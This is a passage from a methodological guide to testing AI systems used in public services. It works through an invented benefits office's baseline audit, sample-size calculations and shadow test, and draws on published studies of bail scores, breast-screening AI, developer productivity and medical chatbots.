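2. **Apply it to all the applications that caseworkers passed over.** 3.53% of 8,500 is about 300 missed cases.
3. **Work out the uncertainty.** The standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary from one random sample to another, is √(0.0353 × 0.9647 ÷ 850), or about 0.63 percentage points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 1.24 points, or about 105 applications. The office has therefore probably missed between 195 and 405 cases.

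The caseworkers find 300 errors and miss about 300, so they catch about half. Given the range for the number missed, the true share could be anywhere between 43% and 61%. The measured baseline looks quite different from the one in the records.

| Yearly figure (invented) | According to the records | After measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Applications investigated | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors found | 300 | 300 |
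| False alarms | 700 | 1,200 |
| Missed cases | None recorded | About 300 (195 to 405) |
| Hours spent choosing and investigating | 11,000 | 12,000 |

The auditors sample only the passed-over applications because the office already has results for the rest. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives an example in which 70% of cases are in the passed-over group, and 300 checks within that group give as much assurance about missed cases as 431 checks across all cases. The benefits office saves a smaller proportion of checks because its passed-over group contains 85% of applications. Its 850 checks within that group are equivalent to about 1,000 across all applications. This saving depends on investigators having judged their own cases correctly, so the auditors should recheck some of those too.

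An audit also has to be thorough. For SNAP, Chohlas-Wood explains, state auditors review a random sample of households every month, re-examining each file, interviewing the household again and gathering new information about its circumstances. At ten hours a case, the invented office's audit would take 8,500 hours. A lighter check of three hours a case would take 2,550 hours but would miss some errors. The office can estimate how many by mixing in 50 old cases with known errors, without telling the auditors which they are. It could also cut the sample to a quarter, but the range would double in width.

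People who don't reply can distort the result more than chance does. If 40 of the 850 never answer and the auditors treat all 40 cases as correct, the estimate stays at 300. If all 40 cases had an error, it would be 700. The auditors should phone or visit people who don't answer their letters, and report how many cases they could not resolve.

The audit could also do harm, since about 820 of the 850 applicants have done nothing wrong. The office should keep paying them while it checks, and tell them it chose them at random.

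Thirty errors are too few to divide by group. If applicants with limited command of the language make up 15% of the sample, they account for about 128 cases and perhaps four or five errors. The office would need to sample more of these applicants to get a useful baseline for them.

### Which baseline to use

The usual baseline is the current process, because people will keep experiencing it if the office rejects the system. But that process may not have a clear aim. Liu and colleagues describe research by Johnson and Zhang on housing vouchers, where the rules for which categories of people get priority reflected ideas about who deserves help, local ties, and health needs. If a model predicts only one of these, such as health needs, a tester can't call it more accurate than the rules without first deciding what the vouchers are for.

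A second possible baseline is the current process improved without AI. The Department of Defense asks teams whether AI would achieve anything that a non-AI tool could not. The state that timed its SNAP checks had a cheap option of this kind. It projected that extra checks before payment, directed by three simple rules, would cut its payment error rate by about 25%. A cut of that size would lower the national rate from 10.62% (US Department of Agriculture [USDA], 2026) to about 8%.

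Chohlas-Wood also simulated the use of AI in such checks and found that choosing cases by statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags for possible errors. The simulation uses errors found in real audits, but Chohlas-Wood had to assume that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags are right. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that, without flags, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each part of a case. Checking both earned and unearned income therefore takes 20 minutes in the simulation, whereas the state's caseworkers did it in less than five. Chohlas-Wood reports that the conclusions largely hold with other review times, but an office should use its own measured times before relying on the seven-to-one ratio.

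The hypothetical office could write its own selection rules. If these reduced false alarms from 1,200 to 1,000 and an AI system reduced them to 950, the AI system would prevent 250 false alarms, but only 50 more than the rules would. The office could then ask whether those 50 justified the system's price. A manager may object that she can get money for an AI project but not for better rules. If that is true, the present process is the realistic alternative, but the official who decides should still see the AI system compared with both the present process and the better rules.

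The third option is to compare the system with no process at all. The office spends 12,000 hours a year to find 300 errors, or 40 hours per error. If a typical error costs less than 40 hours of staff time, the office might do better to investigate far fewer people, however they are chosen. But more people might make false claims if there were no investigations, so the current total of 600 errors is not a reliable forecast of the total without them.

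Any baseline goes out of date. The National Governors Association's *NGA Statement on SNAP Payment Error Rates Data* points out that the 10.62% payment error rate covers October 2024 to September 2025, largely before states began a coordinated effort to reduce errors. Someone who compared a system launched in 2027 with that figure would credit the software with the results of that effort. Running the old and new processes side by side avoids this.

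A team also cannot measure the caseworkers and the software separately and assume that the two together will perform somewhere in between. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield, with the work divided between people and AI in various ways. The combined systems' results did not always fall between those of people alone and AI alone. This was only a simulation, but it is a good reason to compare the old process with the whole new one, including the staff who will act on the software's output.

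### How a wrong baseline misleads

If nobody measures the old process, the new system can get credit for results the old process already achieved. A supplier could advertise that its software finds 300 errors a year, even though caseworkers were already finding 300. The office would also overlook benefits it was about to lose, such as informal checks that spare 500 applicants a formal investigation.

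An idealised baseline has the opposite effect. An AI system that raises 1,000 false alarms and misses 250 errors would look worse on both counts than the office's records, which show 700 false alarms and no missed errors. But it would raise 200 fewer false alarms than the measured process. It might also miss fewer errors, but the audit isn't precise enough to confirm this, because its estimate of the errors the current process misses ranges from 195 to 405.

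People with a stake in the decision will be tempted to choose the baseline that suits them. A supplier may prefer to compare its system with the office's worst month, while a caseworker whose job is at risk may prefer to compare it with the process as the manual describes it. The office should therefore publish its baseline, with the ranges and the method, before anyone sees the new system's results.

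## Turning concerns into measures, limits and sample sizes

The invented office now has a list of concerns and a baseline, but a tester still couldn't say how bad a result would have to be for the new system to fail. So before testing starts, the team decides what to count for each concern, which group to count it in, what limit to set and where the data will come from.

### From a concern to a number

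Judging by the random audit, about 600 of the 10,000 applications contain an error. The office investigates 1,200 of the other 9,400 or so. The team could report these wrongful investigations as 1,200 false alarms, as 80% of all 1,500 investigations, or as 12.8% of all applicants with error-free applications.

One of the three figures can improve while another worsens. Suppose the AI system selected 2,000 applications and 500 of them contained an error. The share of investigations that find nothing would fall from 80% to 75%, which an investigator would welcome, but the number of people wrongly investigated would rise to 1,500, or 16% of honest applicants. The concern is about applicants, so the team should measure an honest applicant's chance of being investigated.

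These are some of the rows in the invented office's plan.

| Concern | Measure | Group | Limit | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful investigation | Share of honest applicants whom the office investigates | All honest applicants; separately, those with limited command of the language | At most 3 points above the present 12.8% | Investigation results, with random audits to estimate how many applicants are honest |
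| Delayed payment | Days before anyone reads an applicant's documents | Applicants under investigation | Average no longer than the present six days; nobody waits more than 14 | Dates stamped on documents |
| Missed letter | Claims closed for lack of a reply before anyone has spoken to the applicant | Applicants with limited command of the language | None | A review of every closed claim |
| Time saved | Hours spent choosing and investigating | All 40 caseworkers | At least 600 fewer than the present 12,000 a year | Timed logs from sample weeks |
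| Mistakes caught early | Average overpayment when an investigator finds the mistake | Applicants who made an honest mistake | At least 10% smaller than now | Payment records |

The last two rows list gains, each with a minimum. Without one, the office could count a saving of 20 hours a year as a success. The team also reports the number of missed errors alongside the hours saved, because the office could save hours by investigating fewer people and miss more errors as a result.

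### Convenient substitutes

The figure an organisation already has often differs from the one it needs. In American health care, for example, hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared its scores with medical records at a large hospital. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm treated them as healthier. If it had ranked equally sick patients equally, the share of Black patients among those it picked automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

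A tester who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The mistake was choosing cost as the measure of need. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%.

The benefits office could make the same mistake by treating the absence of an appeal as a sign that an investigation was fair. Applicants who read the language poorly may be the least likely to appeal, even if they have the most reason to. Before relying on a substitute measure, the team can measure what it stands for directly in a small sample and check whether the two agree in each group. For example, it could phone 50 people from each group who didn't appeal and ask what happened to them. If the substitute works for one group but not another,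 the team shouldn't use it to compare them.

### What staff do with the output

The investigators' work affects nearly every row of the table, so the plan has to cover the investigators too. In 2024 the Department of Defense (DoD) published a framework for testing human systems integration, which is how well people and a system work together. The framework has 13 concepts, including workload, reliance, function allocation and invisible work. DoD's 2025 guidebook lists human systems integration among the areas to test early, to avoid costly rework.

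Workload is the demand a task makes on someone's time, attention and effort, so hours alone don't capture it. If the software picks harder cases, an investigator may finish the same number in the same hours but go home exhausted. The office can count overtime and unopened files, and use a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which has people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand and frustration. The office should first collect ratings under the old process, since a score of 60 out of 100 means little without a baseline.

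Reliance is what people do with the system's output, as opposed to trust, which is how they feel about it. Agreement rates are a poor measure of reliance. Suppose an investigator reviews 100 test cases, and the software is right about 80 and wrong about 20. The investigator follows it in 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20. They agree with it 90% of the time, but they accept 70% of its mistakes. They also overrule it four times when it is right, so 82 of the final decisions are correct, only two more than with the software alone. To measure how often people accept the software's mistakes, testers have to include cases in which they know it is wrong.

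Function allocation means deciding which jobs go to the software and which to people, and checking whether the people have what they need to do theirs. In the invented office, the software selects the applications and an investigator is supposed to catch its mistakes. An investigator who can't see why the software chose a case, or who needs a manager's permission to drop one, can't do that job properly. Testers can compare several divisions of labour, such as one where the software selects 1,000 applications and caseworkers choose another 500. They can also switch the software off for a day to find out whether staff can still do the work.

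Invisible work, such as the office's 500 unrecorded checks, can easily be lost when the process changes. A new system also creates invisible work that would not appear in a log of investigations. Caseworkers may learn to retype an employer's name until the software recognises it, or spend ten minutes reassuring a caller whom the system has selected.

The framework combines observed behaviour, surveys and interviews because each leaves gaps. A log might show that investigations have become an hour shorter, which the office would report as a gain if it had only the log. A survey might show that investigators feel more strain. Only an interview is likely to reveal that they no longer phone employers, because the screen shows a countdown.

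It also rejects "golden crews", operators picked for a test because they are unusually good. They can work around a system's faults, so the results will make it look better than it is. The invented office should choose its investigators at random, include some new ones, give them only the training that everyone will get, and run the test in a busy week. If ten investigators judge 100 cases each, the sample is still only ten people, and their thousand judgements can't show how an eleventh would behave.

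However, the framework focuses on operators and has little about people outside the organisation. An office that followed it closely could learn a lot about its investigators' workload without learning anything about the applicants'. The same concepts can be extended to applicants, who also do work when they answer an investigator's letter. The office can ask a sample of them how many hours they spent on it, how much they paid in bus fares and how many shifts they missed.

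### Asking people and timing them

Staff may sincerely misjudge how much a system has helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI coding tools that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

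The measured times were also self-reported, since the developers logged how long each task took, though the researchers had screen recordings as well. Someone who has just finished a two-hour task can say fairly accurately how long it took, but to say how much time AI saved, they have to imagine doing the same work without it. In the trial, the tasks done without AI supplied that comparison.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, and calls its data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50%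 said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers found their time hard to log because they did other work while an AI agent was running.

The benefits office could have the same problem if it let investigators choose which cases to put into the test. It should assign the cases itself, and report which investigators dropped out and which cases they left unfinished.

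Speed may also be the wrong thing to ask about. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that the project didn't much need. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

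METR (2026) used a cheaper method, in which a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person, but the time without AI was still a guess.

Surveys are still worth running, because logs can't record whether an investigator feels able to overrule the software. But the office should use timed cases for the "time saved" row.

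### The ARIA approach to combining measures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried one method of combining several kinds of evidence in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests an application in three ways. In model testing, an engineer runs a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for a realistic task. NIST explains that red teaming can uncover harmful behaviour but can't show whether that behaviour occurs in regular use.

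*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, or plan meals or trips. NIST (2025) chose these tasks as harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A spoiler, for instance, stood in for private or dangerous information. Seven trained annotators assessed 508 dialogues, and testers filled in questionnaires. One question for field testers was how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Asking this comes closer to measuring an effect than asking whether they liked the answer, although people don't always do what they intend.

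*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) combined the results in a "measurement tree". All answers go onto a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. This is how it worked for one of the meal planners.

1. **Combine the answers to each question.** Field testers' answers on whether the information was complete, for example, came to 3.59.
2. **Combine the questions.** This gave 2.03 for the field testers' own views and 3.56 for the annotators' judgements of the same kind of session.
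3. **Combine the two sources.** Their average, 2.80, was the score for field testing. Red teaming scored 3.39 and model testing 6.30.
4. **Take the highest of the three.** The overall score was therefore 6.30.

The main attraction of the method is that anyone who doubts the 6.30 can trace it down the tree to its sources. They can also see how much the score depends on the rule used at each step. If the last step had used an average, the meal planner would have scored 4.16. Taking the highest score means that good field results can't offset bad model tests. But the lower steps use averages or medians, which can hide a great deal. The field-testing score of 2.80 includes a 7.42 for superfluous information. Superfluous information is a trivial fault in a recipe, but the average could equally hide a fault that endangered people with allergies.

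The 6.30 also comes from a small sample, since the scripted test for meals had only eight prompts. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that small samples produced the high scores. They suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators caught, or that the scripted prompts didn't resemble real use. Some judgements were difficult even for annotators. When asked whether an application had broken a rule, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times in the pilot's uncalibrated data. They couldn't tell in 111 cases, which a form offering only yes and no would not have recorded.

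The three applications that Greenberg and colleagues scored in the pilot repeatedly produced stilted dialogue and superfluous content and broke rules, though people judged them more favourably than not. The scores have no margins of error, so the researchers warn against using them to rank models. The pilot had 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, whereas NIST's earlier plans mentioned several thousand participants, some of them in control conditions. The scores cover users' experience and the quality of answers, but not the effects on anyone else whom an answer might affect.

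In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarises a separate NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests.

The benefits office can use the same three kinds of testing. It can run old applications through the software, watch investigators use it, and have the volunteers who try to get false claims past it serve as the red team. A tree is also a good way to lay out the results, but the office should set its limits on the individual measures, because a combined score could pass even if applicants with limited command of the language did much worse than others.

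### No-worse margins

The limit of 3 points on wrongful investigations is a no-worse margin, the largest deterioration the plan will tolerate for a group. The office has to set a margin above zero because no test of finite size can show that two rates are exactly equal.

The margin should be chosen by considering its effect on people. With 9,400 honest applicants a year, a margin of three percentage points would allow 282 more wrongful investigations. If, as the panel estimated, 17 in every 100 of the people wrongly investigated fall behind with their rent, about 48 more households would be in arrears. The official who will decide on the system should see these figures before agreeing to the margin. Weighing them against gains for other people is part of the decision on the system.

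The test needs enough people to rule out a rise larger than the margin. Finding no statistically significant difference in a small test does not show that the new system is no worse, although people often conclude that it does. Suppose the office compares 100 honest applicants under each process and finds the same rate, 12.8%, in both. With so few people, the new system's true rate could still be nearly 8 points higher.

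### How many people the test needs

The number of honest applicants needed under each process, or in each "arm" of the test, is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ m²

Here p₁ is the rate of wrongful investigation under the old process, p₂ is the expected rate under the new one, and m is the margin. The values of a and b depend on the risks the office will accept. With a = 1.645, a system worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing. With b = 0.842, a system exactly as good as the old process has an 80% chance of passing. Statisticians call these settings a one-sided 5% level and 80% power.

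For the office, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.128, so the part in square brackets is 2 × 0.128 × 0.872, or 0.2232. The first part is 2.487², or about 6.18. With a margin of 3 points, n is 6.18 × 0.2232 ÷ 0.03², or about 1,530. With a margin of 1 point, n is about 13,800, because a margin one-third the size requires nine times as many people.

The next table shows what this means for an office that sees 9,400 honest applicants a year. It assumes that about 1,410 of them have limited command of the language and that their present rate is also 12.8%.

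| Margin | Honest applicants per arm | Extra wrongful investigations a year the margin allows, whole office | Time to test the whole office | Time to test the language group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 550 | 470 | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| 3 points | 1,530 | 282 | 4 months | 2 years 2 months |
| 2 points | 3,450 | 188 | 9 months | 5 years |
| 1 point | 13,800 | 94 | 3 years | 20 years |

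The figures hold only if the two processes are equally good. If the new system is truly 1 point worse, which the 3-point margin allows, the office would need about 3,560 people per arm to have the same chance of passing it. If the system is 1 point better, the office would need about 830.

Once the results are in, the office calculates the difference between the arms and adds 1.645 standard errors, which is about 2 points here. If 12.8% of one arm and 13.3% of the other were wrongly investigated, the rise could plausibly be as large as 2.5 points, and the system passes. If the second figure were 14.3%, the rise could be 3.5 points, and it fails. The second result means that the office hasn't ruled out a rise of more than 3 points, though it doesn't prove that there is one. The plan should state in advance that such a result counts as a failure.

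The office can save time by running both processes on the same applications. The sample size then depends on how often their decisions about honest applicants differ. If they differ for 10% of honest applicants, equally often in each direction, the test needs about 690 people in total instead of 3,060. This works for comparing whom each process selects, because the caseworkers and the software can each make a choice without access to the other's. It doesn't work for comparing the effects of selection, since a family can't both receive its rent money on time and have it held back.

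### Small groups

Two years is a long time to wait for an answer about applicants with limited command of the language, and the groups most at risk are often the smallest. It is still better to keep the same margin for small groups, since widening it to make testing easier would mean tolerating more harm to people because there are few of them. Evaluators can use paired judgements where possible, pool data with a neighbouring city, or admit that the test can't settle the question and keep measuring after launch.

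Each extra group also makes a good system more likely to fail. With five separate groups and an 80% chance of passing each, a system exactly as good as the old process would pass all five only about a third of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the office would need about 2,800 people per arm in every group. It should therefore name the few groups whose results can block approval, and treat results for the others as grounds for a closer look.

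Some concerns involve too few cases for even paired data to help. The office sends only about 150 investigation letters a year to applicants with limited command of the language, and about 15 of them miss the deadline. To rule out a rise of 5 points in that rate, it would need about 890 letters, or six years' worth. The limit for missed letters in the office's plan is therefore a promise rather than a rate. Nobody's claim will close until someone has spoken to them, and a reviewer can check every closed claim.

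### Harms that never appear in the test

Suppose 300 honest applicants go through an investigation during the test and none loses their home. The office can't conclude that the risk is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no evictions among 300 people would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of up to 1% is still plausible. Statisticians call this the rule of three, under which the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n after n cases without an event. With 1,200 wrongful investigations a year, a 1% rate would mean 12 families losing their homes each year.

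To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, the office would need 3,000 cases without an eviction, which would take two and a half years at the present rate. It can learn more quickly by tracking an earlier event, such as rent more than a week late, because that happens far more often. Since late rent is a substitute for eviction, the team should check with the advice charities how often late rent leads to eviction, and whether it does so more often for some groups. The plan can also require a pause and an inquiry after a single eviction.

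The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those to come. Neither was true of the robotaxis in San Francisco's power cut. In the benefits office, a software update could hold back hundreds of payments in the same week, even if the test had recorded no failures. The team has to test for that separately, by simulating the failure and measuring how long staff take to release the money.

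## Comparing the old process with the new one

The hypothetical office's plan now has measures and limits, but the office still has to choose how to run the comparison. Some methods put nobody at risk, while others let an unproven system affect people's rent money. It makes sense to start with the safest method and move to riskier ones only if the system passes, because a test on old files can rule out a bad system before it hurts anyone.

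### Replaying past cases

In a replay test, the team runs the new system on past cases whose outcomes it knows. The benefits office could put last year's 10,000 applications through the software in a day without changing anybody's payment. Most of the work is in preparing the records. The software must get only what the office knew when each application arrived, because a payslip that an investigator obtained later would make the software look better than it is. The team also needs cases that the supplier didn't use for training. MITRE reports that some government agencies have forgotten to hold back any data for testing.

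Replaying old cases through an AI system can predict its live performance well. Before a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, researchers tested the same version of the software on old mammograms. It gave its highest risk score, 10 out of 10, to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. When radiologists used it on the trial's first 40,000 women, 208 of the 244 cancers they found (85%) had a score of 10.

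Some of the old mammograms also came from women whose cancer was diagnosed only between screenings, and the software gave 45% of those cancers the highest score. But a high score on an old image doesn't show that a radiologist would have called the woman back because of it. To find that out, researchers had to give radiologists the scores and watch what they did.

A replay also depends on recorded outcomes. The benefits office has them only for the 1,500 applications that caseworkers investigated and the 850 that auditors checked at random, so it can count mistakes only on those applications.

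### Shadow tests

A shadow test runs the new system on live cases while the old process still makes every decision. It takes longer than a replay because the team has to wait for cases to arrive, but it uses current applicants and data, including forms with missing pages. Staff must not see the system's output, or they may start to follow it and spoil the comparison.

Half of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, worked as a shadow test. After an arrest, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person on a signature or require a cash deposit (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring formula that uses the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner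 and colleagues, 2024) compares the recommendations with judges' decisions in 943 cases where the judge had not seen them.

The judges and the formula disagreed in 30% of these cases. Judges required cash bail in 25% of all the cases, and the formula recommended it in 36%. A court could tell from these figures, before the formula had affected anyone, that following it would mean requiring cash bail from many more people, but not how judges would react to seeing its recommendations.

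The benefits office runs its shadow test for a year, so that it covers seasonal workers both in and out of season. The software's choices go into a file that caseworkers can't open. By the end, the caseworkers have investigated 1,500 applications and the software has chosen 1,200, including 840 that the caseworkers also investigated. The office learns the truth about the caseworkers' 1,500 from its normal investigations. Auditors check the 360 that only the software chose, while the office keeps paying those applicants. At ten hours a case, this takes 3,600 hours, far more than any other part of the test.

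During the year, staff also ask every applicant which language they read most easily. Judging by the office's records, 1,500 applicants a year had limited command of the language, but the new count is 2,000. The table shows the result, and all the figures are invented. The last two columns assume that 6% of applications in each group contain an error, which is the rate for the whole office.

| Group | Errors caught, old | Errors caught, new | False alarms, old | False alarms, new | Share of honest applicants investigated, old | Share of honest applicants investigated, new |
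|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 applicants | 300 | 330 | 1,200 | 870 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| 2,000 with limited command of the language | 60 | 66 | 240 | 300 | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| 8,000 others | 240 | 264 | 960 | 570 | 12.8% | 7.6% |

Overall, the software raises 330 fewer false alarms and catches 30 more errors, though the true gain in errors caught could be anywhere from about 6 to 54. The software caught 90 errors that caseworkers missed and missed 60 that they caught, so the standard error of the difference is about √(90 + 60), or 12.

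The new process produces 330 fewer false alarms overall, but applicants with limited command of the language get 60 more, an increase of a quarter. The other applicants get 390 fewer. The plan allows an honest applicant's chance of investigation to rise by at most 3 percentage points, and the office checks the result against that limit.

1. **Find the rise.** The group has about 1,880 honest applicants. Their chance of investigation goes from 240 ÷ 1,880 to 300 ÷ 1,880, a rise of 3.2 points.
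2. **Count the disagreements.** Both processes chose 180 of the same honest applicants. Caseworkers alone chose another 60, and the software alone chose another 120.
3. **Work out the uncertainty.** The standard error is √(60 + 120 − 60² ÷ 1,880) ÷ 1,880, or about 0.7 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives a plausible rise of up to 4.4 points, and subtracting them gives 2.0.

The system therefore exceeds the limit for this group. The rise is too large to be due to chance, although the true rise might be slightly under 3 points. The six extra errors caught in the group could easily be due to chance. The team can read the 120 applications that only the software wrongly chose and look for what they have in common.

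The shadow test leaves other rows of the plan blank because nobody acted on the software's choices. It can't show whether more letters went unanswered or how much time investigators would save. It also counts a two-hour informal check and a full investigation alike. At present, 700 of the 1,200 false alarms lead to a full investigation. If investigators fully investigated all 1,200 people the software chose, 870 of those investigations would be false alarms. The investigations alone would take 12,000 hours, which is the total time the office now uses for investigations, informal checks and choosing cases, so the office would save no time. The office decides that investigators should keep using informal checks for small doubts. It will need a test that involves them to find out whether they do so under the new process.

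### Simulated use with real people

A team can study how people use a system by having real users work on invented cases, so that no mistake affects anyone's claim or health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem.

Three doctors wrote ten stories about someone falling ill and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each used one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

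When the researchers gave the models the full details of each case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right response about as often and named a relevant condition more often. A tester who had examined only the models would have expected a large benefit that people did not get.

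In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave incomplete information. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but most of the conditions they suggested were wrong, and people were poor at picking out the right ones. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

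Bean and colleagues also tried a popular shortcut, having a second language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right response 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, both higher than the real people. Their results on a given story only weakly predicted how well people chose the response, and did not predict how well people named conditions. A benefits office that had a language model play its applicants could be just as badly misled about its real applicants.

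The data are from August to October 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced all three, so the percentages don't describe today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but couldn't say whether their users would also do better. The participants also weren't ill, and a person in pain might panic or read the advice more carefully.

The method is cheap compared with a live trial. Participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. When a technical fault stopped the models from answering, the researchers paid the 98 people affected and replaced them. That was reasonable in a study of the quality of advice, but an office testing effects on people should count such failures as results, because real applicants would have to put up with them.

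Test conditions also need to resemble real ones in ways that may seem unimportant. In Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield simulation, a larger map with the same density of mines greatly changed how some combinations of people and AI performed relative to others. An investigator who handles 20 test files well in a quiet room may not handle 200 real ones well.

### Randomised live trials

To find out whether a cancer went unnoticed or a family fell behind with the rent, evaluators have to let the new system influence what happens to real people, because invented cases have no such outcomes. The most reliable way to compare the two processes is to assign people at random to the old or the new one over the same period. Apart from the process used, the two groups will then differ only by chance, and a busy season or a change in the law will affect both.

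The Swedish breast screening trial assigned 105,934 women in this way between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on higher-scoring images, marks around suspicious areas. A radiologist always made the final decision to call a woman back. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) report the results.

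| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer called back | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which generally have a worse outlook than those found at screening. Under the trial's plan, the AI group could have at most 20% more of these cancers, or about 35 more for every 100,000 women. The AI group had 12% fewer. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI process passed narrowly. This is good evidence that the AI process is not worse than two radiologists by more than the agreed margin, but it doesn't prove that using AI prevents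 such cancers.

The 44% fall in readings is a large gain where radiologists are scarce, although the researchers counted readings and didn't time them. The value of finding more cancers is harder to judge. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, against 45 in the control group. Some of these cancers would never cause trouble, and treating those only does harm. About half of the increase was in high-grade cancers and none was in the lowest grade, which is somewhat reassuring.

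All the images in the trial came from one make of machine and were read at one centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced. The researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the software works equally well for every racial and ethnic group. Such narrow testing is common in medicine. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) cites a review of 130 approved AI medical devices, 93 of which had not been evaluated at more than one site.

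Live trials are also slow. The last results appeared almost five years after the first woman joined, because the researchers had to wait two years for cancers to show up between screenings. Software changes faster than that. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms and run updated versions of the software on them, which would make better replay tests possible.

#### People alone, software alone, and both together

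In the other half of the Wisconsin trial (948 cases), judges saw the PSA's recommendation before deciding. They agreed with it in 76% of cases, compared with 70% when they hadn't seen it, but they required cash bail about as often as before.

It is harder to tell whether the judges' decisions got better. A judge can be wrong by releasing someone on a signature who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have done neither. The missing-outcome problem hides the second kind of mistake. Random assignment solves part of that problem.

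Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, and about 700 in each would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Judges who see the score release 600 of those 700, so they demand bail unnecessarily from 100 people. Judges who don't see it release 590, so they demand bail unnecessarily from 110. The researchers never learn that the total is 700, but they can count the 600 and the 590, and the difference of ten would be the same whatever the total was. This holds only if the score affects people solely through the judge's decision, which would not be the case if a judge told people their scores and this changed how they behaved.

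The benefits office could use the same reasoning to do fewer audits. Suppose it splits applications at random into two equal groups and uses the old process on one and the new process on the other. If the new process finds 15 more errors, it also misses about 15 fewer, with some variation due to chance. The office would still need audits to learn how many errors each process misses.

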